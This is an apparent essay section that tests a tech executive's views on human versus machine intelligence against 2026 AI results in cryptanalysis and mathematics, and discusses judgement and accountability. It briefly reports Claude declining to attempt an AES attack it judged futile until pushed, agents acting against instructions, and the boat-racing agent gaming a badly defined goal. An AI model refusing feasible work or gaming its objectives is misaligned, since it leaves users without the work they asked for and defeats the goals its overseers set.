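The first came in July 2026 and concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. Some of its designers work at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of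 points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could exploit it. Nobody had established whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry of this kind that an attacker could find efficiently.

Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based cryptographic scheme, in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked as agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. One agent dismissed the main idea as unworkable, but another made it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical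 to break. The attack is an algorithm and its main idea came from the model, so Hon's statement that "computers' algorithms all come from humans" is no longer true.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which two others relied. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on fewer than one in ten. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math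 problems* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro setting, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that many of the proofs are also available in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hon's formula of AI + HI fits these results badly, since people contributed little beyond choosing the problems.

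It fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis much better. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and on a single line in the complex plane. If so, the number of primes up to x never differs from a smooth estimate by much more than √x × log x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, 17 million lines long and written in Lean, that he had found with Claude.

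A day later, the maintainers and users of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they report that dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier. Several independent checking programs then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without error and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

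Hardly anyone had expected this result so soon. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus had pointed to about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In his own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right analogue, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He expects other mathematicians to be astonished by Claude's proposal to link about √X constructions, called theta lifts, in a chain to handle a sum of length X.

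Hon could reply that all this merely rearranges what people already knew. There is something in that. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, wrote that the HAWK attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" but extends well-known tools. The Riemann proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics either, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, according to Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. The neuroscientist compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any human could. He also mapped five Lean proofs by field. The steps of the Riemann proof spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps join two different fields, the highest figures of the five. (He is no mathematician, as he says himself, and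 a program sorted the steps largely by file name.)

But people also rearrange what they know. Zador recalls that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. Tao considered such a connection a breakthrough too. Hon's own example of someone who had an idea without data was Einstein, who wrote his theory of gravity in a geometry of curved spaces that Riemann had worked out sixty years before. If Claude's work doesn't count because it recombines human knowledge, then Einstein's doesn't either. The raw material in this case was also not all human. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz describes it, starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

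Einstein chose his question and changed the concepts people use to ask it, which the models have not clearly done. He turned gravity from a force into the shape of space and time. People chose the problems for both companies' models, and Riemann's was 167 years old. This human lead is narrower than the one Hon claimed in 2016, and it may not be secure. The Lean and Mathlib communities write of "the new ideas in this proof", and until mathematicians have digested it, nobody can be sure how deep those ideas are. The evidence is also limited to tasks with a clear measure of success, since a proof in Lean either passes or fails and a working attack recovers the key. Hon distinguished such tasks from those without a clear measure in 2017, and he expected machines to do well at them.

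His remark about "what" and "why" can also be applied to the Riemann proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", a remark McBurnett (2026) repeats in *After the heroes*. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share and gain insight from, so this one does not qualify. Mathematicians have good reason to want insight, but the fact that human readers don't grasp the argument is no evidence about who or what had the ideas. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, takes the opposite view, that AI has overtaken people in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. He likens the proof to Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that no expert had foreseen. The comparison is fair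 as a measure of surprise, but "overtaken" is harder to defend on this case alone, because a mathematician with a plan for the problem was working alongside the model.

### Will and control

Hon's remark that a machine by itself is "like a dead horse" has held up better than his remark about algorithms. In a second project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first declined to look because it judged that nothing easy remained to be found. A researcher noted that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and told Claude to search for new ideas. Over the next three days, Claude needed only three more substantive prompts, each telling it to aim higher or stick to the target. It then found a method that makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster, which two researchers spent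 nearly a month verifying. Claude found the algorithm, but it relied on people to push it to try. Its reluctance is only limited support for Hon's remark, though, since a few typed sentences of encouragement were enough to overcome it.

One reply to Hon is that machines can escape control without being conscious. Support for this used to consist of theory and an example from a boat-racing game, but OpenAI has since published cases of its agents acting against instructions.

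## Hon's position in the age of agents, 2022 to 2026

By the summer of 2026 Hon was describing AI as something that acts. In Taipei and Beijing that July, two years after he retired from Microsoft, he set out his view of the new systems. It is unclear what he thought of ChatGPT when it came out, or exactly when his emphasis changed. He sits on the boards of two chip companies, MediaTek and Ambarella, so he still has a stake in the technology.

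In *AI+HI*, the abstract for a talk at National Taiwan University on 16 July, Hon (2026) wrote that AI was becoming "a general-purpose engine for cognitive work" and increasingly took the form of agents that plan, use tools and learn from feedback. He asked whether it might "eat software" by replacing the simpler products that companies now rent online. He wrote mainly about the division of labour between people and AI. As AI takes on more "computation, perception, and cognition", he wrote, "judgment, taste, responsibility, context, and wisdom" become more valuable.

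### The dialogue in Beijing

The Beijing event marked seventy years since the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 summer meeting that launched AI as a field. Hon spoke there with Tie-Yan Liu (刘铁岩), head of the Zhongguancun Academy, which organised the event with its sister research institute. Liu had worked under Hon at Microsoft Research Asia, and the press accounts record no disagreement between them. The fuller account is *拆解AI竞争新逻辑* ("Taking apart the new logic of AI competition"), a 28 July article by Zheng Xinwei that the Securities Times (证券时报) took from National Business Daily. Zheng quotes some of Hon's remarks and paraphrases the rest.

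Hon said that AI rests on algorithms, data and computing power. In Zheng's paraphrase, an algorithm is a method of computing the solution to a problem, data carry history and memory, and computing power makes the algorithm run. This definition of an algorithm no longer includes who devised it, which had been the centre of Hon's argument in 2016. The list of three is standard, and it explains fairly well why language models arrived when they did. Training one takes roughly six calculations for each weight, for each fragment of text. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion fragments, so it needed about 3 × 10^23 calculations, far more than anyone could have afforded when Hon was a student.

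Hon told the audience that "language is everything" (语言就是一切) and returned to the point repeatedly. According to Zheng, he held that people are distinctive because they invented writing as well as speech, and writing lets knowledge pass between generations and places. A network trained on text therefore starts with much of what people have worked out over several thousand years. This is a better explanation of why language models contain a bit of knowledge about everything than anything Hon said in the 2010s, when he thought of broad knowledge as a human advantage.

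Zheng then writes that language models succeeded because they have 读懂 ("read and understood") all the world's knowledge. The sentence has no quotation marks, and the word is Zheng's. Even if Hon used it, he may have meant only that the models answer questions correctly, so the sentence is not evidence that he admitted machines understand in any stronger sense. The claim also can't be literally true, because people never write down much of what they know.

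Hon said that AI has evolved from a machine that answers one question at a time into an "autonomous executor" (自主执行者). Ten years earlier he had compared a machine by itself to a dead horse. The two remarks are compatible if "autonomous" describes how the agent does a job and a person still decides which job it does. For example, an agent asked to cut a company's computing bill may choose which servers to shut down, but it would not have started without the request. The choice of means can still matter as much as the choice of goal, particularly if one of those servers runs something important.

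Zheng reports that Hon was surprised that agents disrupted programming first, a field that used to be closed to anyone without training in computer science. His own distinction between clear and disputed success could have led him to expect this, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Programmers had also put an enormous amount of code online, which developers could use to train models, so the knowledge that kept outsiders from programming was no obstacle to those models.

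Hon said anyone can now be a good programmer if they can think a problem through, know what they want and know how to check the result. Checking work and defining the "standard for completion" (完成标准) are the abilities that matter more. For example, if a theatre asks an agent for a page that sells tickets, the agent may produce one that works except when two people buy the same seat at the same moment. Someone has to think of that case, include it in the definition of "done" and test for it. OpenAI's boat-racing program also went wrong because its goal was badly defined.

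Hon expected this to change jobs. He thought the boundaries between product managers, developers and testers were blurring, and he pointed to the demand in Silicon Valley for "forward-deployed engineers" (前沿部署工程师), who write code and also work out what the customer needs. He added that companies would have to reconsider how many people they employ.

He was much more cautious about robots. Zheng sums up his view with the saying 知易行难, "easy to know, hard to do". Hon thought self-driving cars were probably the most advanced part of physical AI and that even they were not fully mature. His seat on Ambarella's board makes this caution somewhat more credible, since the company makes chips for such machines and would gain from a more optimistic forecast. But the caution is hard to reconcile with his slogan. If language really were everything, robots would have improved as quickly as chatbots. The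 roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. People have written down far less about physical skills, such as carrying a full cup across a room, than about writing code.

Zheng's article also lists three problems from the Dartmouth programme that remain unsolved: robust general intelligence that keeps learning, models that people can explain and trust, and machines that do original science on their own. The list comes from Qin Tao (秦涛), the academy's vice-president, whom Zheng interviewed at the event. A reader could easily attribute it to Hon because it closely resembles his old complaints.

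### What Hon repeats and what he leaves out

Hon still pairs AI with human intelligence, as he did in about 2016, when Koh interviewed him about the relationship between the two in *When AI meets HI*. He also still holds that judgement and wisdom belong to people. It was hard to tell in 2017 where he placed cognition, but his position is clearer in the Taipei abstract, where he includes it among the things that AI is taking on.

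In 2016 Hon named creativity and judgement as human strengths. In the 2026 abstract he keeps judgement, drops creativity, and adds taste, responsibility and context. In Beijing he said that once everyone can generate things, "your taste and value judgement" (你的品味和价值判断) matter most. Creativity in his earlier sense was the ability to produce something new, whereas taste is the ability to pick the good one out of a hundred new things. It is sensible to stress taste now that producing new things takes almost no effort, but this is a smaller claim than the earlier one, and it has the same weakness of shifting as machines improve.

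The accounts of his 2026 remarks also don't mention consciousness, the "why problem" or the claim that algorithms come only from people. A talk abstract and a couple of news reports are too short to show that he has given up these views, and he may have been speaking to audiences more interested in jobs and companies. He also spoke before most of the evidence against his views came out. Anthropic published the attack on HAWK on the day Zheng's article appeared, and the mathematics results came in the autumn.

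Hon never says he was wrong. He comes closest when he expresses surprise about programming and when he remarks, again in Zheng's paraphrase, that AI has kept changing his understanding of intelligence since he first encountered it in 1984. Some of his earlier statements, such as his cautious forecast of January 2017, need no correction.

His strongest current claim appears in 科技日报's *AI时代人类智慧将更具价值* (2026) ("Human wisdom will be worth more in the age of AI"), a 19 August report by Wu Yefan that seems to describe the same dialogue. Wu writes that Hon believes setting direction, making judgements and bearing responsibility are 始终 ("always") the core functions of people. As in Koh's interview, "always" appears in the reporter's paraphrase, not in a quotation. 证券时报 quotes Hon as saying that people's core value is moving from "how to build" to "what to build, why to build it, who is responsible"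 (建造什么、为何建造、由谁负责).

### Choosing what to build

Hon could mean that machines are bad at choosing what to build, or that people should choose no matter how good machines become at it. Only the first is a claim about ability, and researchers have begun to test a similar claim.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety work and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. The model's score is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would match 55 or more of the 92 labels, or about 60%, roughly once in 25 attempts. If ten models had all guessed, the best of them would have done that well about a third of the time. The gap between the model and humans is harder to explain by luck, since a judge who is right 77% of the time would get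 about 71 pairs right and would hardly ever drop to 55.

Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* describes a November rerun in which two of them scored close to chance and Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, scores between about 40% and 60% are compatible with guessing, so a score slightly under half would not mean that Astra's taste is worse than chance. Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, but whatever improved its play did not carry over to judging proposals.

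These results are good evidence for Hon, but the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and even people would miss nearly a quarter of the labels. Many experts thought Move 37 was a mistake when AlphaGo played it. Finding out whether a model's choices were better than the experts' would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the outcomes, which could take years.

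Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a very different result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents at Anthropic did alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend. They had to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

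This partly fits Hon's division of labour, since people had defined the failures and the agents found out how to fix them. But thinking of promising methods and deciding which one to pursue also takes judgement, and the agents did that better than people. Unlike the proposals in TASTE, these failures had a score, so an agent could try a poor idea, see that it failed and try another. Bad judgement then wastes only some computing time. A model choosing between two proposals on paper gets no such correction.

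Whether a task can be left to machines therefore seems to depend more on whether it gives quick feedback than on whether it concerns "how" or "what". Agents can settle some questions about what to build. A company could have them put a hundred small phone games on sale and keep the three that people buy, without anyone exercising much taste. It could not decide whether to build a new kind of reactor that way. "Context", another item on Hon's list, looks even less secure as a human advantage, because a company can give an agent much of it by opening its files and correspondence.

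Hon's emphasis on the value of judgement also does not establish that people in general will be worth more. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheap, the others usually gain in value, provided that they stay scarce. Human judgement stays scarce only while agents judge worse than people do. Even then, one person with good judgement may direct work that used to employ ten, and it is much less clear that the other nine would gain than that the person in charge would. Hon expects companies to reconsider their size.

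### Who answers for it

Being responsible for a decision, in the sense that matters here, means owing other people an explanation and being someone they can sue, dismiss or punish. No test score could show that a machine should be responsible in this way, because skill makes mistakes rarer but doesn't determine who is accountable for them. Even a surgeon with a better record than any colleague needs the patient's consent and has to answer for a mistake.

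In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about 650 Canadian dollars in damages over incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight, which the airline's rules did not allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A more capable chatbot would probably have stated the rule correctly, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to any mistake it did make.

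Legislators could change this. The law already treats companies as persons that own property and pay damages, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots. A country that did this for AI agents would be deciding who should bear the losses. So "always" is too strong here as well if Hon means it as a prediction. It is much easier to defend as a view of what people ought to do, and it fits his older position that society should regulate the humans behind the machine.

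That position was simpler when a machine had one designer. An agent's mistake may involve the laboratory that trained the model, the company that built a product on it and the customer who typed the request. Hon asks "who is responsible" but has not yet given an answer. The person nearest to the machine can easily be blamed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never correctly predicted her path. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they had little control over.

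Ability does matter to responsibility indirectly, because as agents improve, their supervisors will find mistakes less often and will find it harder to keep looking or to follow the work at all. Hon is right to emphasize checking, but supervisors need something to check against. Mathematicians had programs that could test every step of the Riemann proof, but a manager who approves an agent's plan to close a factory has no such program.
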